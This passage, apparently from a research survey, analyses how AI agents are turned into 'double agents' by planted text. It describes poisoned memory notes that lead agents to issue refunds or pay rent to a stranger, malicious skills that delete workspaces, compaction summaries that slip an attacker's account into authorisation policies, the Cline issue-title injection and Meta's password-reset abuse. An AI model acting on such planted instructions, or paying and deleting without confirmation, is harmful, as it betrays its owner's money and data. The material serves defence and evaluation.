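| Opus 4.6 | 75.0 / 80.0 | 40.0 | 65.4 / 60.8 | 3.3 | 100.0 |

Opus 4.6 acted on 80 per cent of false memories but only 40 per cent of false statements made earlier in the same conversation. The researchers had written those memories into the file themselves, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks for CrAIBench's suggestion that models trust their memory more. When Opus had to save the text first, the published totals imply that about 48 per cent of the memory attacks worked from start to finish. Multiplying the table's rates for saving and acting would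 give 60 per cent. The notes Opus wrote may have been less persuasive than the researchers' versions, or Opus may have been more willing to save less dangerous text.

The two kinds of skill attack differ even more. In one case, the model ran a skill's program for looking up the computer's internet address without reading it first. The program returned the right address but deleted the agent's whole workspace in the background. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the programs and refused to run suspicious ones, which explains its lower rate.

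Under the five conditions, a program like this is ordinary malicious software, so only the attacks through written instructions count as double-agent attacks. These succeeded 38 per cent of the time on average across the four models, compared with 68.3 per cent for all capability attacks.

Owners have reason to be careful about skills. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26 per cent of about 31,000 public skills contained at least one vulnerability, though many of these vulnerabilities may be honest mistakes.

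### Why a false habit makes a payment look routine

Wang, Tu and colleagues demonstrate one knowledge attack on their project page. They plant a note saying that the owner regularly refunds recent charges to prevent disputes with customers' banks. When asked in a new session for the usual round of refunds, the agent reads the note and issues six refunds worth $867.97 without asking for confirmation. Without the note, the agent treats a batch of refunds as a significant financial step and asks first.

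The note changes what the agent takes to be normal for this owner, without ordering it to skip the confirmation. An agent that asks only about unusual payments then has no reason to ask. A false record of eleven earlier rent payments to the stranger's account could also make a twelfth look routine.

Identity attacks exploit the agent's trust in a person or place. In one, the owner's profile lists an attacker's address as the owner's backup location. When asked to back up its settings, the agent uploads a file of keys there. It still identifies the file as sensitive but treats the destination as approved.

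A false refund habit is easier to expose than a false backup preference, because Stripe's records would show that the owner had never issued such refunds. There may be no comparable record of the owner's backup preferences.

The requests that trigger these attacks are somewhat artificial. An owner is unlikely to ask for the usual round of refunds if they have never refunded customers in batches, or to mention a backup location they never set up. The rent theft is an exception, because the owner really does ask the agent to pay the rent every month.

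### Whose message was it?

The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, a messaging app owners use to talk to OpenClaw. On the project page, the injection is a message in the user's role that asks the agent to add a note to its memory, and the agent treats it as a normal request. The high saving rates for memory therefore mostly reflect agents writing down what their owner seems to tell them, which owners want them to do.

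To do this, an attacker would need the owner's Telegram account or unlocked phone, or a place in a group chat whose members the agent obeys; an email address alone would not be enough. Someone with that access could also ask for the refunds directly and answer "yes" when the agent asked for confirmation. Unlike a direct request, though, the false note keeps working after the owner has recovered the account.

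In some tests, agents save an outsider's text much less often. In MPBench, OpenClaw saved 8.33 per cent of plausible false facts from outside material. If an agent saved the stranger's email at that rate, and the note then worked as often as the false memories did on Opus 4.6, about 7 attempts in 100 would succeed. This estimate is rough because MPBench used a different model and different tasks.

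This objection matters less for the trigger phase. Once a false note is in the memory file, it can mislead the agent the same way whether it came from a hijacked Telegram account or an email, unless the agent has a record of its source.

### What counted as a success

Wang, Tu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action without asking for confirmation, which they call "reckless execution". They verify this from outside the agent, for example by checking that an email arrived or that Stripe recorded a refund. If the agent refuses, asks a question or otherwise stalls, they count the attack as defended.

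This makes the results easy to score but leaves out attacks that succeed after the agent asks a question. If the rent assistant asked for confirmation with the stranger's number already filled in, and the owner said yes, the question would still count as a defence.

The same rule can also make agents look worse. An agent that cancels subscriptions when told to may be doing what its owner wants, but the scenario counts this as a success for the attacker if the agent doesn't ask first. Some of the 24.6 per cent in the unpoisoned cases may be of this kind.

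### Warnings and checklists

The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest attack rates. The first adds facts to the agent's memory, such as that refunds can't be reversed. The second adds rules to its identity files, such as to confirm before acting on outside services. The third is a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist the agent goes through before any action with real consequences.

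| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules in identity files | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| GuardianClaw, loaded each session | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist did best, even against attacks on the files that the other two defences were meant to protect. Warnings sit in the same context as the planted text, where a false habit can outweigh them. With the checklist, the model examines the action itself. It checks whether the action goes back to a clear instruction from the owner; a stored note or an inferred habit isn't enough without confirmation. It also checks whether the action can be undone, how many items the action affects, whether soft wording hides its effects, and whether the instructions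 make sense coming from their source.

The agent almost never opened the checklist by itself, so installing it did little. The researchers had to load it at the start of each session, and they recommend that owners automate this.

The results probably overstate how well the checklist works. The same researchers designed the attacks and tested the defence, and the checklist includes a specific warning about phrases like "the usual", which the refund request contains. The checklist also often tells the agent to ask for confirmation, and they counted every such question as a success. The study doesn't report how often the checklist interrupted legitimate work, so an agent that asked about everything could have scored just as well.

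It might also miss the rent theft, because the owner clearly instructed the agent to pay the rent and the payment is a single transfer of the expected amount. To catch the theft, the model would have to apply the question about instructions to the account number as well as to the payment.

GuardianClaw worked poorly against skills because a program can do damage without the model choosing the harmful step. For example, the model decides to look up an internet address, which passes every check, but the program deletes the files. If all 14 attacks using programs still succeeded, as they had without any defence, then the success rate of the 12 using written instructions fell from 75 to about 22 per cent, which suggests the checklist worked only against written instructions. The researchers recommend signing programs, running them in sandboxes, and requiring a person's approval before they run.

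### Locking the files

The researchers also tried to stop planted text from being saved at all. They told the agent to show the owner any change to its knowledge or identity files that could affect later sessions, and to wait for approval before writing it. This cut the average injection success rate across the four models from 87.0 to 5.0 per cent.

But the rule also blocked honest updates, such as recording a refund policy or a new contact. The agents made all of these updates without the rule and only about 6 per cent of them with it. Sonnet 4.5 saved 16.8 per cent of the attacks and 13.2 per cent of the honest updates, so it showed no sign of telling them apart. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that letting an agent learn conflicts with keeping it safe, because attackers poison the same files the agent learns through.

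The conflict may be milder than it appears from these numbers. The rule forbids the agent to propose a change and write it in the same message, so an obedient agent would leave even a legitimate note unwritten until the owner replied. The study describes no such reply, and many of the blocked updates may only have been pending. In daily use, the owner would have to answer an extra question for each note. But an attacker who controlled the owner's Telegram account, as in the injection phase, could also approve the false note.

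If the agent had to ask the owner only about notes based on outsiders' text, it would interrupt the owner less, but it would need a record of where each piece of text came from (its provenance).

### Harm after the attacker has stopped

*From Assistant to Double Agent* also tests OpenClaw, and tries to define lasting harm precisely. In the benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues built for it, an attack succeeds if

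$$P_{leak} \lor P_{act} \lor P_{persist}$$

is true of the record of what the agent read, said and did. $P_{leak}$ is true if a piece of marked private data gets out. $P_{act}$ is true if the agent uses a forbidden tool or does something else the scenario rules out. $P_{persist}$ is true if harm occurs after the attacker has stopped sending anything.

The rent assistant would meet the last condition if the stranger's only email arrived in March and the April payment went to his account. The same payment could also meet $P_{act}$ if the scenario forbade paying unknown accounts. The persistence test is therefore most useful for separating lasting attacks from immediate ones, but this would require a separate success rate for the test, which Wang, Xu and colleagues don't report.

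Their main results concern attacks within a single task. They planted text in the result of an agent's first step and measured whether it made the agent call a particular risky skill in the next step. The tests used 131 skills for tasks such as sending email and transferring funds. With no defence, the strongest attack succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 61.9 per cent on GPT-4o mini and 52.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Surrounding the prompt with protective text cut these rates to between 17.1 and 22.0 per cent.

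In separate tests of memory, with 40 cases for each task, attackers extracted a marked item from long-term memory in 54.0 to 62.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and changed one in 60.4 to 71.5 per cent. Items from the current session were harder to extract or change. Adding an instruction meant to restrict harmful actions reduced the success rate for changing long-term memory to between 17.3 and 20.4 per cent.

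The attacker requested the changes directly in the prompt, so these rates are also weak evidence of what an outsider's email could do. The test ended once the marker in OpenClaw's files had changed, with no later request to show whether the false entry did any harm. The trigger phase in *Your Agent, Their Asset* comes closer to measuring $P_{persist}$, because the harmful action usually happens in a new session.

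### Do stronger models resist?

Wang, Tu and colleagues call the weakness structural because poisoning raised the attack success rate on every model they tested. On Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, the rate rose from 10.0 per cent to an average of 44.2 per cent. The models differed greatly when the attack relied on them reading planted text. Written instructions in a skill worked 75.0 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 per cent on Opus 4.6. Hidden programs worked every time on both, so a better model can help against deceptive text, but stopping the programs requires a safeguard outside the model.

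All four models have since had successors, and Anthropic includes prompt injection tests in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to VentureBeat, the card for Opus 4.6 lists no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts.

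Later models did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that single attempts succeeded 0.43 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos Preview in the same kind of computer-use test. For browser use without safeguards, the success rate fell from 80.41 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 0.68 per cent with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent with Opus 4.8. The browser result doesn't show that attacks are impossible, because even a true success rate of about 2 per cent could produce no successes in 129 independent tests.

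Progress seems to have continued into late 2026. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 came out in September, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection had improved. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its card also has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

None of these figures measures whether a model saves a false note in one session and acts on it in another. In its Opus 5 card, Anthropic summarises the agent safety tests as covering malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and resistance to prompt injection.

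Good scores on injection tests don't guarantee resistance to poisoned memory. Opus 4.6 stopped every attack in the coding environment and ignored almost all the instructions hidden in skills, but it acted on 80 per cent of the false memories in its files. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but training a model to spot commands from outsiders may not teach it to question a plain statement in its own notes about where to send the rent. Newer models may have improved here too. Researchers could check by repeating the trigger phase on Fable 5.2 with notes that the agent had saved from an outsider's email.

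## Permissions drawn from the owner's request, and what summaries do to them

A more resistant model attempts fewer mistaken payments, but the bank still allows those it attempts. Fixed permissions either block payments to both the owner's plumber and a stranger or allow both. Request-derived authorisation tries to avoid this by creating a new, narrow permission for each of the owner's requests.

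### A policy for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. Before the agent runs any tool, a language model reads the owner's request and the list of available tools, and writes a policy. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values the agent may pass to it, such as an amount or an account number. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can carry on with the rest of the task.

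Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay $1,400 in rent to the landlord's account, which ends in 4471. The policy might contain this rule:

$$\text{allow pay}(to, amount)\ \text{ when }\ to = \ldots 4471\ \wedge\ amount = 1400$$

If the stranger's email later leads the model to pay a different account, the call matches no rule and fails. The following week, when the owner asks the assistant to pay a plumber and gives the plumber's account, a new policy allows that payment instead. The bank's check depended only on identity, action and resource, but the policy also depends on what the owner asked for. The stranger can't influence the first version of the policy, because the model that writes it hasn't read any email yet.

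Many requests don't contain everything the agent needs, however. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. Only after opening the email does the agent learn that it has to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. Progent therefore lets a model propose a new policy after a tool returns something. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows, and $P'$ is the proposed policy, a program that proves logical statements checks whether

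$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, learning the user's Slack name narrows the policy, because the agent may now post only to that name. One of the recent messages also contains an order to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If that order leads the model to propose permission to send email, that is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

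With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though the researchers set it to approve every expansion. The initial policy alone brought the rate down to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the request allows. The rent theft is close to such an attack when the owner types only "pay the rent", because the policy writer doesn't have the landlord's account details. It can leave the recipient open, which lets the stranger's account through, or wait until the assistant finds an account in an email and proposes expanding the policy to allow it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates based on tool results may loosen the policy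 when those results contain an attacker's text. Progent's proof program will detect that the policy has expanded, but whoever approves the change still has to notice that the account is wrong.

### When a summary takes the place of the request

To write a policy, the system first has to find the owner's request. It identifies the request by position, taking the latest message labeled as the user's. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that compaction can put something else in that position.

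They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Every time, the program inserted the model-written summary as a user message, where a check like Progent's would look for the request. The Codex figure applies to compaction that Codex carries out locally. The code of eight other agent programs and toolkits, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, does the same. This matters more than the large count, which adds little because software that always inserts summaries the same way will do so however many times it runs.

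The summary can carry over text from outsiders. In one case, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an order to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the question doesn't require a payment. When the session is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. If the policy writer treats this as the user's request, it allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

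A later summary could replace the policy only because Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write a new one for each request. Progent's own integrations write the initial policy once per session. But a policy written for a question about the boiler won't let the assistant pay the rent later in that session. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent finished the second task in 7 of 60 cases under the original policy and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new one for each request. An assistant that runs for weeks would need something like the changed version.

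To test whether the summaries' text or their label caused the problem, the researchers supplied the same summaries as user messages and as tool results. On banking tasks, a summary supplied as a user message added permissions to the new policy in 21 of 30 runs, and the policy named the attacker's account in 16. As a tool result, the summary changed nothing in 28 runs. Restating the user's original request added permissions in 5 of 30 runs, but the policy never named the attacker's account.

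This undid most of Progent's protection. When the small model GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, the attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it. In a repeat of the Progent runs, 26 attacks succeeded.

The policy can name the attacker's account only if the summary keeps the number, since the policy writer would otherwise have to guess it. Fei and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct guess is at most

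$$\ell^2 \, 2^{-h}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the policy in characters and $h$ measures, in bits, how unpredictable the number is. For a 2,000-character policy and 16 random digits, the chance is at most one in 2.5 billion. Of the 1,472 summaries they compared, 918 had dropped the attacker's account, address or link, and none of the policies based on those 918 contained it.

A summary that omits the account number can still lead to an unsafe policy, because a policy that doesn't restrict the recipient allows a transfer to anyone. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries without the account number, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer. When the researchers ran the agent under 80 policies that allowed the attacker's action by leaving the recipient open, it completed the action in 26 cases, each time after rereading the poisoned item and finding the account or address there.

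When a summary keeps the number, its wording affects whether the policy writer names the attacker's account in the policy. Gemini CLI's summaries recorded the transfer as blocked by Progent, and the policy named the account in 3 of 20 cases. OpenHands, another programming agent, listed the transfer as pending work, and the policy named the account in 9 of 11 cases.

Other checks that rely on text in the same position have a similar weakness. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, which checks whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, allowed the attacker's transfer in 42 of 180 cases when the summary had kept the attacker's account and in 8 of 162 when it hadn't. The smolagents toolkit labels tool results as coming from the user by default, so an outsider's text can reach that position directly. All 16 banking policies that Progent generated for smolagents named the attacker's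 account. CaMeL, which attaches authority to individual values, let through only 3 of 36 attacks.

### A stated payee and a false notice

Fei and colleagues also tested a version of the rent theft in which the user first tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what is in a notice. The notice comes from an attacker and contains a different account number, but no instruction. After the session compacts, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The policy should allow payment only to the account the user gave.

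The notice either announced a change of account or only listed the account number in a field. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote 320 summaries of the sessions, using the compaction prompts that come with Claude Code and Codex. GPT-4o wrote policies from these summaries and, for comparison, from the user's own messages. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 writing the policies. The table shows how many policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

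| What the policy writer read | GPT-4o as policy writer | GPT-5.5 as policy writer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, after a notice announcing a change of account | 137 of 160 | 68 of 160 |
| Summary, after a notice with only the number in a field | 153 of 160 | 121 of 160 |
| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

With GPT-4o, 290 of the 320 policies based on summaries (91 per cent) allowed the attacker's account. With GPT-5.5, 59 per cent did. The summaries had recorded the account from the notice next to the user's, and the policy writer had no reliable way to tell that only one had come from the user.

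Even when a policy permits a payment, the agent still has to make it. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 mini on the summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 cases under policies based on those summaries. Under policies based on the user's own words, it tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the policy blocked every attempt. The agent tried to pay the attacker about equally often in both tests, so the difference in outcome came from the source of the policy.

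The researchers found the same weakness with summaries from live Claude Code sessions. When the notice had only a field labelled "Rent account:", the resulting policy allowed the rent to go to the attacker in 4 of 5 sessions. The researchers wrote those policies outside Claude Code, so this isn't evidence that its own controls would have allowed the payment.

### Why models flag orders but not account numbers

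The same summarising models flagged planted instructions far more reliably than planted data. When the notice contained an order, every summary that kept the account marked it as suspicious, and none of the 320 policies written for the rent payment allowed the account. For the two notices that contained only data, 30 of the 319 summaries that kept the account marked it as suspicious.

Such warnings do influence the policy writer. In a separate test, the researchers took 150 summaries that had kept the attacker's account or address and added a sentence to each flagging it as a possible injection. The number of policies that named the account or address fell from 92 to 58.

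Models can recognise planted instructions because genuine documents rarely contain anything like them. A real landlord, for example, has little reason to tell an AI model to transfer money. But real landlords do put account numbers in notices, so a summariser that flagged every account number would also flag genuine ones. Torres and colleagues found the same weakness in PromptArmor when they tested it on emails.

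Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty has a limit that no amount of skill can overcome, as long as the check has only text to go on. Their theorem is

$$p_L(\pi) - p_A(\pi) \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $\pi$ is the whole process that turns text into a policy, such as a summarising model followed by a policy writer. The theorem covers processes that learn who wrote each part only from the text itself. $P_L$ is the probability distribution of everything the process reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record, such as the landlord's notice, and $P_A$ is the distribution when an attacker wrote it. $p_L(\pi)$ is the probability that the policy allows a payment to the account in the record if the record is genuine, and $p_A(\pi)$ is the same probability if it is forged. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two distributions are:

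$$\mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A) = \max_E \, |P_L(E) - P_A(E)|$$

where $E$ is any set of possible texts. The distance is 0 if genuine and forged texts follow the same distribution, and 1 if no text could ever be both.

The proof relies on the process treating a given text the same way whoever wrote it. The process can therefore accept genuine records more often than forged ones only to the extent that the two kinds tend to contain different text.

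Suppose genuine and forged notices differ by 0.10, and the owner wants a check that admits 95 per cent of genuine ones. Then

$$p_A \geq 0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$$

so the check admits at least 85 per cent of the forgeries. If the owner insists on admitting no more than 5 per cent of forgeries, the check can admit at most 15 per cent of genuine notices, and most honest changes of bank will fail.

If the attacker imitates the landlord's notices perfectly and nothing else in the text differs, the distance is 0 and the check admits real and fake notices equally often. Fei and colleagues also show that some text-only process reaches the limit exactly, so the limit can't be tightened. A better model can get closer to it but can't pass it.

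The theorem doesn't give the size of the distance in practice, and the 0.10 above is only an illustration. A forger who misspells the landlord's name or gets the rent wrong makes the distance larger and is easier to catch. The limit doesn't apply to a check that has other evidence, such as the bank's record of who holds the account.

### Showing the check only the owner's words

Fei and colleagues' remedy is to give the policy writer only the owner's messages, copied word for word. The agent still gets the summary, because it needs to know what has happened so far.

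When the owner sends a message, the program running the agent attaches a code that it computes with a secret key. At compaction, a trusted component copies all the owner's messages and adds a second code covering the complete list in order. Before Progent writes the next policy, a program called the gate verifies both kinds of code and checks that no message is missing. If these checks succeed, the gate sends the messages to the policy writer. Otherwise, the policy allows no tool calls.

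The code on each message stops an attacker from inserting a forged message. The code on the list stops them from reusing a real one, such as last month's request to pay a deposit. If the owner asks for a payment and then cancels it, the count stops an attacker from leaving out the cancellation. An attacker who tampers with the list can therefore prevent a payment but can't change who receives it.

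The researchers tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, continuing each one after compaction. The next table compares the gate's results with those of simpler arrangements and with results on the same tasks before compaction.

| What the policy writer read | What the agent read | Policies that allowed the attack | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
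| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| The user's words, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| The user's words, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| The user's request, no compaction | Full transcript | 8 | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary. But the test was small, so this result doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 7 per cent, 40 independent cases would produce no successes about one time in 18. Where the gate's policies allowed the attack, the user's request had not specified the recipient.

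Moving the summary to a tool result, without the gate, did just as well in these episodes. The gate has an advantage when a later request depends on an earlier one. In the rent test, the latest message asked only that this month's rent be paid, and policies based on that message alone left the recipient unrestricted in every session. The gate also supplied the earlier message in which the user had given the landlord's account.

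The agent finished fewer tasks after compaction, but the gate seems to explain little of that drop. When the agent also worked from the user's own words instead of the summary, it finished 26 tasks with the gate in place, almost as many as before compaction. One attack succeeded in this setup, and it had already succeeded before compaction.

Eight kinds of attack on the gate itself also failed. In 608 trials, the gate either passed on exactly what the user had written or blocked everything. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

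This protection depends on keeping the secret keys away from the agent, which is harder when the agent can run code on the same computer. Fei and colleagues suggest isolating the gate, for example in a sandbox. They tested the gate on replayed sessions and haven't yet built it into a product.

### OpenAI's change to Codex's reviewer

In a simpler change along the same lines, OpenAI lets Codex use a second agent to decide whether an action may go beyond the sandbox, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that this reviewer considers what the user wants and may approve a risky action the user has explicitly requested. In tests on artificial cases, it refused 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz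 and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, because testers had misled it into approving commands.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically reads a compact transcript that includes user messages, tool calls and tool results. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation. A summary labelled as the user's could therefore supply authorisation the user never gave. In August 2026, a Codex user reported that a summary had presented the assistant's plan as the user's permission, with no attacker involved.

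Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant, whose messages OpenAI ranks below the user's. Fei and colleagues tested reviewers from before and after this change. They added an attacker's payment to live Codex sessions that had just compacted and rewrote the saved summary to present the payment as something the user still wanted. The older reviewer approved 5 of 33 payments, and the newer one approved none. These numbers are small, and a real attacker would need a way to alter the saved session file, such as an agent with permission to write to it.

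With the summaries Codex had actually written, the older reviewer already refused nearly every payment, so it was much harder to fool than the modified Progent. Both versions of the reviewer approved 2 of 33 payments when the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, and none of 18 when the user hadn't.

Fei and colleagues also built a filter, based on OpenAI's principle, that passes on user messages except those marked as summaries. When the conversation stayed within one running program, the filter gave the policy writer the same text as the gate did in all 40 AgentDojo episodes. When the messages passed through a file that the agent could write to, the filter accepted old messages that the attacker had copied back in, while the gate refused them. They tested their own filter, not Codex itself, so Codex may behave differently.

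### When the owner leaves the account to a document

In the two payments that both reviewers approved, the user had let the notice determine the payee. The gate doesn't solve this problem either. If the owner asks the assistant to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, the owner's authenticated request doesn't contain an account number. To allow the payment, the policy has to leave the recipient unrestricted or take the account from the notice, and the text-only limit then applies to the notice.

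Fei and colleagues tried such a request in the false-notice sessions, asking the agent to follow the notice. With GPT-4o as the policy writer, 312 of the 320 policies based on summaries allowed the attacker's account, while none of the 80 based on the user's own words did. But a policy writer that hasn't read the notice can't tell an honest one from a false one, so a landlord who really had changed banks would have gone unpaid until the user typed in the new account number.

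The rent assistant's owner never typed the account number either, so the gate can protect this owner only if they start giving the number themselves. Copying it from the stranger's email wouldn't help, because the gate treats anything the owner pastes as the owner's words.

Fei and colleagues propose authenticating the document's source, for example by having trusted tools sign what they return. A bank's own list of accounts the owner has paid before could qualify. But an email tool's signature on a message would not make the landlord's account number in it trustworthy, because an outsider wrote the text.

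## Reported incidents and demonstrations, tested against the definition

The rent theft is invented, and most of the success rates so far come from laboratory tests, but attackers and researchers have also targeted agents in real products. Eight cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare with the definition's five conditions. The definition requires that (1) the agent's credential is genuine, (2) the attacker does not hold it, (3) the attacker does not change the agent's code or model, (4) planted text reaches the agent, and (5) that text causes an action that is permitted but unwanted.

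Three of the eight cases were attacks on people who hadn't agreed to a test. The other five were demonstrations by security researchers.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. The industries included finance, health and legal services, and one of the companies sold security products.

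The assistant receives the text as a message from its user. Model makers train models to give a user's words more weight than a web page's, which helps the company here. The user can read the full request by hovering over the button before clicking, but few people are likely to.

In Microsoft's illustration, which used a fictional website, one click added the site to an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. For the real links, Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effects, so nobody knows how many assistants later favoured the companies. Success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

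All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as making AI assistants cite a website more often. The practice is therefore closer to aggressive marketing than to theft, but it could still do serious harm. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted recommendation. Third parties could also benefit, because an assistant that trusts a whole website may also trust comments strangers post there.

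Recommendation poisoning only produces biased advice, so it doesn't meet the fifth condition. Although the assistant saves the note with its own memory tool, it makes more sense to treat the note as planted text and ask what the agent does with it later. If saving the note counted as the unwanted action, every successful memory poisoning would be a double-agent attack, even if the note never affected anything.

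### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source programming agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the agent could read the code and respond to reports but not change the code. But it could run commands on the temporary computer where it worked.

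The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a carefully worded title could make the agent install a package containing an attacker's program. His *Clinejection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did this in every attempt on his own copy of the project. The program could then tamper with stored files that Cline's nightly release process would load. That process had access to the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline, so an attacker could steal them.

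Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no response and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry where programmers download software. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline replaced this version after about eight hours.

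The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release didn't start it. Cline checked every version published since December and found no other unauthorised ones. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considered the overall impact low. Nobody has established who published the release or why.

If an attacker got in through the sorting agent, the agent's part in the attack meets all five conditions. It had permission to run commands, and Cline didn't want it to run a stranger's program. The release itself was a break-in, because the attacker published it with a stolen token. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the stored files between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but can't confirm that the attacker used it.

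The agent had fairly narrow GitHub permissions, but it was dangerous because it could run commands on a system that shared files with the release process. Cline now says this setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has stopped using the sorting agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. It has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular automated run.

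### Password resets for strangers

The attack on Meta's support assistant has the most documented victims. Meta introduced the assistant in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, and locked-out Instagram users could ask it for help. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to reset the password of someone else's account and gives a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to take over the account.

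The attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. They also took short, sought-after usernames with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. Their method failed on accounts that required two-factor authentication.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the Meta breach, and reports that it began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta's count for Nebraska covers users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no second login step, and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered. Meta calls that count an upper bound because some users may have reset their own passwords.

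In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta blames a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account, and says the assistant itself "functioned as intended". Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled the outstanding reset links and locked the affected accounts until their owners proved who they were. The Next Web reports that more users said they had lost their accounts after Meta announced a fix.

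Like Meta's assistant, the letting company's agent served a user who wanted to misuse it, but the tenant had to talk that agent out of doing its job to get a year of late fees waived. On Meta's account, the attackers made the same request as any locked-out customer, and a correct check would have rejected it whatever they said. The assistant was a confused deputy because it used Meta's authority for people who had no right to the accounts. But no planted text diverted it, so the case falls outside the definition. If the assistant was supposed to ask for proof of ownership and the attackers talked it out of asking, all five conditions would hold. The steps in the video, as Krebs on Security describes them, include no such persuasion.

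The missing check was also much simpler than one that could stop the rent theft. Meta only had to compare the new email address with the right one, which it had on file, but the owner's bank may have no record of which account belongs to the landlord.

### EchoLeak and the limits of permission

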